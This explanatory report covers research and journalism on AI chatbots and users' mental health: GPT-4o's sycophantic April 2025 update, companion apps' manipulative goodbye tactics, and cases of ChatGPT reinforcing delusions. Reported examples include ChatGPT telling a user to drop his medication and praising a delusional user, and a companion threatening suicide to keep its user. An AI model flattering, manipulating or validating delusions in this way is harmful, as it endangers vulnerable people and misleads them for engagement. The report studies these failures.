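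Relief of this kind does not seem to build up over time. SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026) describes an experiment by Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and others with nearly 300 first-semester university students. For two weeks, some texted a student they did not know, some chatted with a companion chatbot designed to be as supportive as possible, and some wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely. The chatbot did no better or worse than the journal.

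Another kind of trial tested whether companions are unusually habit-forming. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared people assigned to talk to Replika for three weeks with people assigned to play word games. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day trial of this design with 183 participants, in which the word games were more habit-forming than the companion four weeks after the trial ended. People assigned to a companion may differ from those who seek one out.

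Two panel studies, which survey the same people repeatedly, followed users who had made that choice themselves. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four countries over 12 months. Increased social use of chatbots predicted greater loneliness, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but use did not predict a loss of connection. Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analysis was exploratory.

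Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users starting in September 2024 and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Initial intensity of use had no direct link with later well-being, but people who remained heavily engaged spent less time with others and reported lower well-being. The indirect effects were tiny, at 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations. The second survey measured current use, time with others and well-being at the same time, so it is unclear which changed first. For example, someone who becomes depressed may withdraw from friends and turn to the app. The 63% who did not return may also have differed from those who did.

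Averages in these studies can hide differences between users. Researchers from the same Stanford laboratory found lower well-being among people with few social ties who sought emotional support from AI companions, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026). Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports on a review of 12 studies, which concluded that people's bonds with AI can matter to them but that the evidence does not establish true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. According to the review *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, dependency-like use has been documented in some groups, but there is no estimate yet of how much of it chatbots cause across a population.

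### A harm that strikes one person in 10,000

All these studies are good at detecting a modest average change in fairly ordinary users over weeks or months, but they are poorly suited to detecting rare, severe harm. Suppose that a month of chatbot use causes a delusion in one of every 10,000 users. A month-long trial of 1,000 people would then have about a 90% chance (0.9999^1,000) of including no cases. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one, researchers would need about 30,000 participants.

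The harm would not show up in the average score either. If one person in 10,000 went from the lowest to the highest point on the five-point dependence scale, the mean would rise by 0.0004. The smallest significant effects that Fang and colleagues reported were 0.02, fifty times as large. But ChatGPT had more than 400 million weekly users when OpenAI published its study, so one in 10,000 would be more than 40,000 people. Phang and colleagues urged researchers to study the most engaged users, because effects on a small group may vanish in figures for the whole platform.

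A single case of delusions in a trial would be weak evidence that chatbots cause them, since some people develop delusions without any chatbot. If one in 10,000 people developed delusions without chatbots and two in 10,000 did with them, a trial would need roughly 235,000 people in each group to detect the difference reliably by the usual standards, whereas the OpenAI and MIT trial enrolled 2,539.

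The trial's length and recruitment also limited what it could detect. It lasted four weeks, whereas the Belgian man died six weeks after he began confiding in Eliza, and Setzer about ten months after he joined Character.AI. Setzer, who was 14 when he died, would have been too young to enrol. Fang and colleagues also excluded anyone who skipped the daily task three days running or did not complete a survey within 72 hours of its being sent, and 1,558 enrolled participants did not complete the study. Most of them probably lost interest, but a person in crisis would also be likely to miss a survey.

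## Spring 2025: the ChatGPT updates and the incentives not to look for harm

A month-long trial would probably miss the rare user whom a chatbot draws into a delusion, but that user could still write to the company. In March 2025, the month OpenAI published its study of emotional use, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received an influx of puzzling emails. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the senders felt that ChatGPT understood them better than any person had and believed it was explaining deep secrets of the cosmos. Altman passed the emails to some of his deputies and told them to investigate. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, later said that this put the new behaviour "on our radar".

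Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the emails as more like fan mail than complaints, which made them easy to underrate. The reporters don't say how many emails there were or what the inquiry found. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o had missed signs of delusion on 4 August, 126 days after 31 March, and gave its first count of affected users on 27 October, 210 days after 31 March.

### How OpenAI chose the April update

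GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI revised it every few months and released one revision, which staff called GG, in late March 2025. For the next one, engineers built many candidates with slightly different training recipes, then gave the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety to some users in an A/B test.

In an A/B test, a company gives a new version of a product to a randomly chosen group of users and compares their behavior with that of users who keep the old one. Because the groups are random, a large enough difference between them can be attributed to the new version. OpenAI compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. The winner was a version that staff called HH. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it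 daily.

In early 2023, OpenAI hired an audience-measurement firm to track how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, who now runs the product, recalled that some colleagues asked why it mattered whether people used ChatGPT. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure of success at the company.

HH still had to pass what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which staff who know the intended style talk to the model and judge how it feels. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team opened a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy.

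In its own, milder account, published on 2 May, OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and that some had said the model "felt" slightly off. The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was, which affects how much OpenAI is to blame for the release. In both accounts, OpenAI had favourable figures but an unfavourable impression from expert testers, and it released the model. It later called this "the wrong call".

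OpenAI already had a rule against sycophancy in its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should act. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that it was concerning to see the company deploy a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones it wanted. OpenAI had no test of whether a new model obeyed the rule. Anthropic had built an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022, so the obstacle was not technical. OpenAI was also researching emotional reliance, but had not yet made that work part of its pre-release checks.

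In Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), four former US government technologists cited a Financial Times report of 10 April 2025 that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources it devoted to safety testing. Longer testing might not have stopped HH, however, because the planned tests did not measure sycophancy and OpenAI overruled the people who noticed something wrong.

### How liked replies added up to flattery

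In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. In a second post on 2 May, it said the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

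An invented example shows how a change of weights can do this. Suppose a user asks whether a café that serves soggy cereal is a good business idea, and the model drafts a candid reply and a flattering one. The candid reply scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.4 on the likelihood of a thumbs-up, while the flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and the thumbs-up signal has 20%, the candid reply scores higher overall, 0.80 to 0.58, and training makes candour more likely. If each has half the weight, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.70 to 0.65, and training makes flattery more likely. With these scores, the ranking reverses once the thumbs-up signal has more than about 44% of the weight. A small adjustment near that point can change the model's manner a great deal, even if nobody wants a flattering model.

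OpenAI suspected that several changes had combined to make the model too flattering. The update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately. Altman later said that GG, the version from a month earlier, was already too flattering, so the April update probably strengthened an existing tendency.

OpenAI promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily, to add tests for sycophancy, and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B results looked good. The last two promises address what went wrong with HH. Long-term satisfaction is a less dependable guide, because a man whom the chatbot has wrongly convinced that he is on the verge of a great discovery may still be very satisfied with it after two months.

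### Two days for the flattery, months for the delusions

OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April, when Altman announced that it had improved "intelligence and personality". Users complained at once. One had mockingly proposed a soggy cereal café, and the model replied that the idea "has potential". Georgetown Law's brief lists more serious replies, including praise for a user who had stopped taking medication and was hearing radio signals through the walls. Another user reported that after an hour of conversation the model insisted that the user was a divine messenger.

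By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The decision came two days after the full release, and the rollback ended about four days after the release. Users did most of the detecting. Anyone could type a silly question, get an absurd compliment and post a screenshot, and OpenAI's staff could check by typing the same question.

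OpenAI restored GG, the version it had released in late March. Altman had written on X that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had made ChatGPT too sycophantic and annoying, but GG had also brought gains in mathematics, science and coding that the company did not want to lose. GPT-4o remained the default model until OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, 100 days after the rollback ended. The emails to Altman arrived in March, so some may have predated GG. If so, the problem was older than both updates, and withdrawing one of them could not have solved it.

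Over the same spring and summer, some people were talking to ChatGPT for many hours a day as their beliefs grew stranger. The Times eventually found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during such conversations. OpenAI did not see the scale of the problem. Its investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and, as the law required, child sexual abuse material, but were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

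All three targets involve someone who uses the product to harm other people. OpenAI said its pre-launch safety tests also focused mostly on direct harms by a malicious user, although it did test answers to questions about suicide and health. Neither the tests nor the searches would have flagged a person who spends six hours a day hearing that he has discovered a new kind of mathematics, because he is not malicious and breaks no rule.

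Lack of a method does not fully explain why OpenAI was not looking for delusions in its users' conversations. For its study of emotional use, the company had already run automatic labels for loneliness and dependence over more than 3 million conversations. It would have needed new labels for delusions, and clinicians to help define them, but it already had the tools to apply them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries document that the company was not looking, but they do not report that anyone there proposed such a search that spring and was refused. Their reporting therefore does not establish that OpenAI chose not to look.

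In its explanation on 2 May, OpenAI wrote that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much even a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus. The growth may well have surprised the company, but the subject was not new to it. Its staff had argued about vulnerable users of Replika in 2020, and its researchers had begun to study emotional attachment to ChatGPT in autumn 2024.

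### A user in crisis can look like a loyal one

Engagement is how often and how long people use a product, and whether they return. Hannah Wong, OpenAI's spokesperson, told the Times that the company pays attention to whether users come back because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to return to. This inference is fair for most people but badly wrong for a few, because someone who cannot stop talking to a chatbot about a conspiracy also comes back every day.

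Averages hide such people, as they did in the trials of emotional use. In an A/B test with 100,000 users on each version, about 70 users of the old version would show signs of psychosis or mania, based on OpenAI's October 2025 estimate of 0.07% of weekly users. If the new version raised that number by half, to 105, and all 35 extra people went from never returning to returning every day, the share of users who return daily would rise by only 0.035 percentage points. Anyone reading the results would miss so small a change or take it as good news.

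In a complaint of 1 June 2026, Florida's attorney general alleges that OpenAI makes money by having ChatGPT affirm whatever users tell it, and that the company designed the chatbot to prolong conversations because longer use yields training data and paid subscriptions. The complaint gives the example of Allan Brooks, a Canadian who came to believe that he had made a mathematical breakthrough. ChatGPT allegedly told him that he needed a paid subscription to work out the theory fully, and he immediately bought one, which would have appeared in the company's accounts as an ordinary sale.

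In its post of 2 May, OpenAI said that the April update had validated doubts and reinforced negative emotions in ways it had not intended. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarised the Times investigation as showing that OpenAI had optimised the chatbot specifically to boost interaction. The public evidence supports something between these two accounts. The Times reported more narrowly that OpenAI trained the model partly on clicks of approval, then chose between finished candidates partly by how often people returned. Choosing by return rates is not the same as training on them, but repeating it over many updates will tend to produce a model that people return to, whatever the reason.

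### Goodbyes in companion apps

Makers of companion chatbots have a more direct interest in long conversations, because many earn money from advertising, subscriptions or in-app purchases. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied what happens when a user says goodbye. For each of six apps, they ran 200 conversations in which GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and then sent a farewell.

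Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies to a farewell used at least one manipulative tactic, such as making the user feel guilty, hinting at something they would miss, or refusing to let them go. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness app owned by a public benefit corporation, produced no such replies.

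The contrast with Flourish suggests that commercial aims matter, but one app is weak evidence, and the rates for the other five do not closely track their business models. Chai carries advertising and had the lowest rate of the five, while Replika carries none and had more than twice that rate. The audit also did not examine why the apps sent these messages. On some of them users write the characters, so part of the clinging may come from people who wanted a possessive companion, or from a model imitating romantic fiction.

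De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the tactics work. They had 1,161 adults talk to a companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye. Each person then got one randomly assigned kind of reply. In a separate experiment, 1,137 adults read one of these replies, attributed to an invented company, and rated on a 100-point scale how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the user's goodbye | Further messages sent (average) | Further seconds spent (average) | Intention to stop using the app |
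|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hint that the chatbot has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user by the arm, in words | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demanding an answer before the user goes | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Protesting that the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Pleading that the chatbot needs the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people longer, though the ratios look dramatic partly because people who received an ordinary farewell sent almost no further messages. The hint worked best, by arousing curiosity. Several others worked partly by angering people, who stayed to object. Enjoyment did not explain any of the effects. The researchers read 250 of the continued conversations and found that about three-quarters of the users had repeated that they wanted to leave, though their staying would count as a gain in engagement.

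The last column suggests that customer resentment could deter companies from using the crude tactics, which also made people more inclined to criticise the app and to think that its maker deserved a lawsuit. But the hint kept people longest and had no detectable negative effect on any of these measures. Market pressure would therefore discourage the tactics that users recognise as manipulation, but not the most effective one. The experiments involved single short conversations with people new to the app, and the effects might differ for someone who has had a companion for two years.

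Interviews with long-term users suggest that AI companions can put strong pressure on people to stay. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions while aged 18 to 25, 13 of whom also shared excerpts from their chats. Companions coaxed them into further conversation, claimed to need their care and pushed the relationship forward unprompted. One threatened suicide when the user suggested ending the relationship. The researchers recruited on forums such as Reddit and approached people who had posted about their experiences, so the study can't show how common this behavior is.

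### What a company knows can be used against it

A company that studies slow-building harm also creates a record that can be used against it in court. Meta had studied its products' effects on young people for years. In a Los Angeles trial that ended on 25 March 2026, jurors found Meta and YouTube liable for deliberately designing addictive products that had harmed a young user, and awarded her $6 million, according to NYU CCS's *Evidence from CCS Research Center Impacts Landmark Ruling* (2026). Her lawyer had shown the jury Meta's internal research on adolescents, and MLex, a legal news service, reported that her side compared the company's conduct with that of tobacco firms. The defence replied that the evidence did not support reducing a lifetime of hardship to a single factor.

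US states then argued in another trial that Meta's leaders knew of the harm while telling users the products were safe, citing internal documents that included a 2023 staff chat (MLex 2026, reporting from the courtroom). In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion to settle the claims of nearly every state.

A company could conclude that it should do less research. Meta began restricting its research teams after Frances Haugen, a Facebook employee, leaked internal findings in 2021, according to a news report that Currier reproduced on his blog. The National CIO Review's *Meta’s Court Losses Put AI Governance Under New Pressure* describes a wider concern that firms, including those that build AI, will cut back sensitive studies or limit access to the data when the findings carry legal risk.

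OpenAI's candour has exposed it to the same risk. PPC Land reported that Florida's lawyers quoted the company's April 2025 post against it, including its admission that GPT-4o had become overly supportive. On 12 June 2026, a coalition of 42 attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for records that include how it keeps users engaged and how it handles sycophancy, according to Harvey (2026), in *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. OpenAI said that it would respond "constructively" and that it took the concerns seriously (PBS's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026)). An employee who proposes a study of delusions among users now has to expect that a plaintiff's lawyer may use the results against the company.

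In the Meta trials, however, the internal research hurt the company because it contradicted what Meta had told the public. A company that publishes its findings gives plaintiffs less to expose, and not knowing about a harm is a poor defence if a court asks what the company should have known. There is also no public evidence that OpenAI held back research on its users for legal reasons. The parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025, and 62 days later the company still published its estimate of how many users showed signs of psychosis or mania.

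### Reasons to look

Lawsuits also push companies to look for harm. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI conceded that its safeguards could degrade in long conversations, and by November 2025 it was searching conversations for talk of suicide and self-harm. On 14 October 2026 Iowa and seven other states sued the company under consumer protection laws, alleging among other things that ChatGPT encourages paranoia (Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). OpenAI replied that it had already built in protections for children, that it reminds people to take breaks, and that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. That average does not describe the few who spend many hours.

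Concern for its reputation also influenced OpenAI, which withdrew HH within days because its most vocal users mocked it, even though HH had won the A/B test. But this kind of pressure works only when outsiders can see the failure.

GPT-5 is the best evidence that OpenAI did not base every decision on engagement. It was less validating than GPT-4o and pushed back against delusional thinking. In October 2025, the advocacy group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University compared the two models and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford laboratory, said it still could not pick up harmful patterns over a longer conversation. OpenAI said it had improved its safeguards for long conversations. Many users disliked GPT-5 and called it colder, but OpenAI did not make GPT-4o the default again.

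That October Turley declared a "Code Orange" to all employees. He wrote that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the new, safer version was not connecting with users, according to four employees who could see the message. An attached memo set a goal of raising the number of daily users by 5% by the end of the year. That month Altman also wrote that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and OpenAI announced that it had trained ChatGPT to avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs. By late November customers could choose a "friendly" or "quirky" personality. The two changes were compatible, since a chatbot can be warm without agreeing to everything, but the number of daily users doesn't measure whether ChatGPT is doing that.

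## How online communities and journalists identified a pattern in 2025

In spring 2025, OpenAI could see how often people came back to ChatGPT, but not what was happening in their homes. Relatives saw a husband stop sleeping or a sister stop taking her medication, and when they went online for advice, they found strangers describing the same changes. By the end of June, relatives, forum moderators and reporters had named the problem and published evidence from users' own conversations.

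### Relatives compare their stories

One of the earliest attempts to collect cases came from a patient's relative. Etienne Brisson, 25, ran a house-painting business in southern Quebec when his uncle went into hospital. He first approached policymakers, lawyers and academics in Canada and the United States, according to The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain*. By his account, they knew that AI was causing or worsening mental health problems but had no proper research on it. He then began collecting stories from people who were describing such experiences on Reddit. At the end of March 2025, with his relative still in hospital, he launched a support group called the Human Line Project, according to Patriquin's *Meet the Quebecer leading the human resistance against AI*. The same month, a mother complained to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency.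 Hers was one of seven complaints about delusions, according to *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*.

Public recognition began on Reddit's r/ChatGPT forum, in a thread titled "ChatGPT induced psychosis". The thread's start date is uncertain. Rolling Stone published an article about such stories on 4 May 2025, and DailyAI's *ChatGPT Is Making People Think They’re Gods and Their Families Are Terrified* reported on 9 May that the thread was gaining traction. The Week's *ChatGPT psychosis* quotes a Reddit post about the chatbot speaking to someone as if he were "the next messiah". Tangermann's *ChatGPT Users Are Developing Bizarre Delusions*, written for the technology site Futurism, summarises Rolling Stone's interviews. A woman whose marriage had ended said that her husband cried as he read ChatGPT's messages aloud to her, and that it called him a "spiral starchild" and "river walker".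 Another person's partner believed that it had given him blueprints for a teleporter.

Relatives who read each other's posts could recognise the chatbot's style. Users described in DailyAI's article had received the title "spark bearer", and The New York Times' *They Asked an A.I. Chatbot Questions. The Answers Sent Them Spiraling* (2025) describes an accountant, Eugene Torres, whom ChatGPT counted among the "Breakers". These invented titles are stronger evidence of a common source than a belief in a special mission, which is an old theme in delusions. The users didn't know each other, but they were all talking to the same product.

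ChatGPT's confessions to different users were also similar. When Torres accused it of lying, it replied, "I lied. I manipulated. I wrapped control in poetry." According to OPB's *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (2026), it also confessed to a user named Small, calling itself "the voice that betrayed you". Small then went back through her conversations and began to wonder whether she was the only one.

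Rolling Stone's article of 4 May is the first firmly dated public description of several cases as one phenomenon, although the title of the Reddit thread may have described them that way a little earlier. The article appeared 1,226 days after Chail's arrest at Windsor Castle, about 20 months after the Danish psychiatrist Østergaard published his hypothesis, and only 34 days after the end of March 2025, when Brisson's uncle was already in hospital. OpenAI acknowledged the problem 92 days after the article and gave its first count 176 days after it.

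Comparing stories could connect events that would have looked unrelated in police records. A farmer named Andrew told the Times that his wife, Allyson, had attacked him in late April during an argument about ChatGPT. She was spending hours a day using it to talk to what she believed were nonphysical entities. Andrew told a friend who works in AI, and the friend posted the story on Reddit and received many similar ones. One came from Kent Taylor, whose son Alexander had died in April. Alexander had come to believe that OpenAI had killed Juliet, an entity he loved and spoke to through ChatGPT. He charged at police officers with a knife, and they shot and killed him.

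In June 2025 Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave an internal presentation on protecting vulnerable users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that employees approached him afterwards, and some described the difficult experiences of family members or friends.

### Moderators see many posters at once

Moderators of a large forum read posts from thousands of people, so they can see patterns that are hard to see from the single case a relative usually knows. 404 Media's *Pro-AI Subreddit Bans 'Uptick' of Users Who Suffer from AI Delusions* reported that the moderators of r/accelerate, a pro-AI Reddit community, had quietly banned more than 100 people. The moderators said these people believed they had made an incredible discovery, created a god or become one. In an announcement, one moderator noted an "uptick" that month and described language models as "ego-reinforcing glazing-machines"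 ("glazing" is slang for flattery). The announcement was posted by 10 June, when Futurism's *People Are Becoming Obsessed with ChatGPT and Spiraling Into Severe Delusions* (2025) quoted it.

The moderators favoured AI, so they had little reason to exaggerate its harms. They had also been banning people before they announced it, so the announcement did not prompt the posts. But they had no medical training and were judging strangers by what they wrote, and some posters may have been writing fiction or using several accounts. The moderators published no figures for earlier months, so outsiders cannot tell how large the increase was. They banned people to clean up the forum, which removed the posts from view but did nothing to bring the writers to a doctor.

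Futurism reported that delusional posts also appeared on forums that OpenAI hosted on its own website. A mother told Futurism that she had tried to contact OpenAI through the app about her son's crisis and received no response. Torres sent an urgent message to customer support, which OpenAI had not answered by 13 June. OpenAI therefore had access to complaints and public posts, in addition to the emails that reached its chief executive in March.

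### Reporters obtain the conversations

Some users took their stories to the press themselves, often on ChatGPT's advice. For months, the Times's technology reporters had received messages from people who thought the chatbot had revealed a world-altering truth, such as a plan by billionaires to end civilisation. ChatGPT had told them to expose it. The Decoder's *NYT reporter says ChatGPT is steering users who are losing touch* reports that ChatGPT repeatedly recommended one reporter, Kashmir Hill, and described her as "empathetic" and "grounded".

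ChatGPT's advice to contact journalists made some kinds of cases more likely to come to light than others. Someone who believes he has uncovered a conspiracy may well write to a newspaper, but someone who has withdrawn into a private romance with a chatbot has no reason to. ChatGPT had also sent such users to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, who told the Times that others might be going "more quietly insane".

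Futurism relied more on friends and relatives. In the article on the Rolling Stone story, Tangermann had asked readers to write in if they or someone they cared about had struggled, and accounts kept arriving while the site prepared its 10 June article. Several people supplied screenshots. In one exchange, ChatGPT told a man that the FBI was targeting him and that he could access secret CIA files with his mind, and assured him, "You are not crazy." Futurism showed the material to two psychiatrists, Nina Vasan of Stanford and Ragy Girgis of Columbia, and both considered the replies harmful.

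The psychiatrists could judge whether a reply was safe for a person with psychosis, but not whether the person had psychosis or when it began. Worried relatives also choose which screens to photograph, and they are likely to choose the worst ones.

Three days later, on 13 June, the Times published an account based on a much fuller record. Torres, 42, had used ChatGPT for spreadsheets and legal advice before May, when he asked it about the theory that the world is a computer simulation. For a week he talked to it for up to 16 hours a day. It told him to give up his sleeping pills and anti-anxiety medication, take more ketamine and see fewer people, and he did. He gave the Times his transcript of that week, which is more than 2,000 pages long. The psychologist Todd Essig examined parts of it and called the exchanges dangerous.

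The longer record included moments that a few screenshots might have missed. About five days in, Torres wrote that he had seen a message telling him to get mental help, and that it had then disappeared. ChatGPT attributed this to "the Pattern's hand". Later it told him that it had deceived 12 other people in the same way. Nothing in the article supports that number, and a chatbot cannot look up how many users it has deceived, so ChatGPT was probably continuing the story.

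Gruber (2025), a technology blogger, objected on the day the article appeared. He accepted that ChatGPT had fed Torres's delusions but saw "zero evidence" that it had caused them, as the article's opening sentence suggested. The transcript supports this distinction. Torres and his mother said he had no history of mental illness that might explain a break with reality. But he had recently been through a difficult breakup and was already taking ketamine, which can make the world seem unreal.

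On 28 June, Futurism's *People Are Being Involuntarily Committed, Jailed After Spiraling Into "ChatGPT Psychosis"* (2025) reported more serious outcomes. One man had asked ChatGPT for help with a construction project about 12 weeks earlier. He came to believe that he had created a sentient AI, and his wife found him with a rope around his neck. Doctors committed him to a psychiatric hospital against his will. Another man, who managed his schizophrenia with medication, stopped taking it during a romance with Microsoft's Copilot. He was arrested in early June and spent several weeks in jail. Joseph Pierre, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, reviewed details of the cases and agreed that they appeared to be a form of delusional psychosis. He had seen similar cases in his practice.

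In written statements in June, OpenAI told the Times that it was working to reduce ways ChatGPT "might unintentionally reinforce or amplify existing, negative behavior", and told Futurism that it had hired a full-time clinical psychiatrist. OpenAI did not admit a failure in either statement, but it did on 4 August.

Wall Street Journal reporters found ChatGPT conversations that search engines had indexed, according to Online Journalism Awards' *The Dangerous Consequences of Chatbot Delusions*. They collected a large number and in early August reported that chatbots were reinforcing beliefs about religious awakenings, otherworldly origins and scientific discoveries. Because the conversations did not come from complaints, the reporters avoided the bias of a tip line, but they saw only conversations that had ended up on the open web. The description calls the work the first deep dive into the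 subject in the mainstream press, but the Times's article had appeared more than six weeks earlier.

Each story also led to others. In July, the Journal profiled Jacob Irwin, a man with autism whom ChatGPT had encouraged to believe he had made a scientific breakthrough. A tip from a resident of Greenwich, Connecticut, then led the paper to Stein-Erik Soelberg, who had killed his mother and himself after posting long ChatGPT conversations online. A reader of that coverage sent a tip about a user of Google's Gemini.

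| Date in 2025 | Publication | New evidence | Days after 4 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 May | Rolling Stone | Accounts from several relatives and users | 0 |
| 10 June | Futurism | Screenshots that two psychiatrists reviewed | 37 |
| 13 June | The New York Times | Named users, a transcript of over 2,000 pages and a death | 40 |
| 28 June | Futurism | Involuntary hospital admissions, a jailing and a psychiatrist with similar patients | 55 |
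| Early August | The Wall Street Journal | A large collection of publicly indexed conversations | About 90 |
| November | Hill and Valentino-DeVries | Nearly 50 crises, nine people in hospital and three dead | Over 180 |

The Times's November figure counts people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, whether or not the chatbot caused them. It is a minimum because it includes only cases reporters could find and check. OpenAI's 0.07% estimate for signs of psychosis or mania corresponds to about 560,000 weekly users, roughly 11,000 times as many. The two figures measure different things, since most of those users may have been ill for other reasons and many may never have reached a crisis. Even so, the gap suggests that reporters could have seen only a small part of the problem.

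### The Human Line Project

Brisson's group grew out of conversations among a few people on Reddit. By January 2026 it had about 200 members, according to Michigan Public (2026). It runs a server on Discord, a chat platform, and connects people with lawyers and mental health professionals. The National's *AI users are reporting spirals into paranoia, delusion and psychosis* (2025) quotes a member named Thomas, who saw others doing "the same stuff I was doing six months ago". Someone who has recently recovered from a delusion may recognise an early one more quickly than a doctor who has never seen a case. Thomas also found it "scary how common it is", but the group cannot show how common such experiences are elsewhere, because everyone in it has had one or knows somebody who has.

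Some members found the group through news coverage. Pulitzer Center describes a user of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, who found it through an article. The Logic reported in 2026 that the project had helped 357 people since its founding, and The Slop, a site relaying BBC reporting, later gave a figure of 414 cases in 31 countries. The totals have risen over time, but they can't be used to measure the group's growth because members, people helped and cases may overlap without being identical.

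The project records what people tell it, and some give it their chat logs. A log can show what the chatbot said and when, but not whether the user had been ill before, was taking drugs or had stopped sleeping for another reason. The project reports that more than 60% of its members had no history of mental illness. If accurate, this would mean that chatbots are associated with delusions well beyond the people already known to be at risk. But many people with a first episode of psychosis have no previous diagnosis, and a support group has no medical records to check its members' answers against.

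### Why the reports came when they did

At about the same time, OpenAI updated GPT-4o twice and extended ChatGPT's memory, the number of users was rising, and after 4 May the press was telling people what to look for. Each of these changes would leave different evidence.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Model updates | More cases per user after each update, and fewer after its withdrawal | Several spirals began in March or April, but Torres's began after the April rollback |
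| Expanded memory | An increase among paying users from 10 April and free users from 3 June | Memory carried delusions between chats, but some spirals had already begun in March |
| User growth | More cases, at an unchanged rate per user | Users rose from about 400 million to 500 million between March and June |
| Press attention | More reports after 4 May of cases that began at any time | Articles brought in new cases, but emails and complaints had arrived in March |

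User growth is the weakest of these explanations for a sudden wave. An increase from 400 million to 500 million users would raise the number of cases by a quarter if the rate per user stayed the same, but reporters and moderators went from hearing about almost no cases to hearing about many within weeks. Growth could still have mattered over a longer period by steadily adding cases that nobody was counting.

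Press attention explains the speed better, since relatives who had worried alone now knew that others shared the problem and knew where to write. But it does not explain everything, because Altman received his puzzling emails in March, before any article about the pattern, and Brisson was already collecting stories.

The timing of the model updates fits only some of the cases. The March version arrived late in the month, and Allyson and Alexander Taylor both began the conversations that went wrong sometime in March, so either may have started before it. The Times reported that users' experiences predated the April version and continued after OpenAI withdrew it. The divorced woman in Rolling Stone's article met her ex-husband at a courthouse earlier in 2025, after his obsession had ended their marriage, so it probably began before either update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute the change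 in ChatGPT's manner to a series of updates that year, which could include earlier ones. These dates would fit an older tendency that grew stronger in the spring, but they would also fit a small, steady number of cases that people suddenly began to report.

Some evidence about the model came from testing rather than from people who chose to report their stories. Vie McCoy, the chief technology officer of an AI research firm, became interested after a friend's mother had what McCoy called "spiritual psychosis". She gave 38 models prompts that suggested psychosis, such as claims that the user was divine. GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, affirmed the claims 68% of the time. The tests show that it would readily agree with such beliefs, but a single round can't show whether it had become more agreeable since 2024.

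OpenAI has the data that could distinguish between the explanations. It could check the conversations from its A/B test of the April version for signs of delusion, and compare users of the new version with those who kept the old one. If 0.07% of users showed such signs under the old version, two groups of about 112,000 people each would give an 80% chance of detecting a 50% increase. The test would need to have run long enough for delusions to develop, and OpenAI has not said how long it kept the groups separate.

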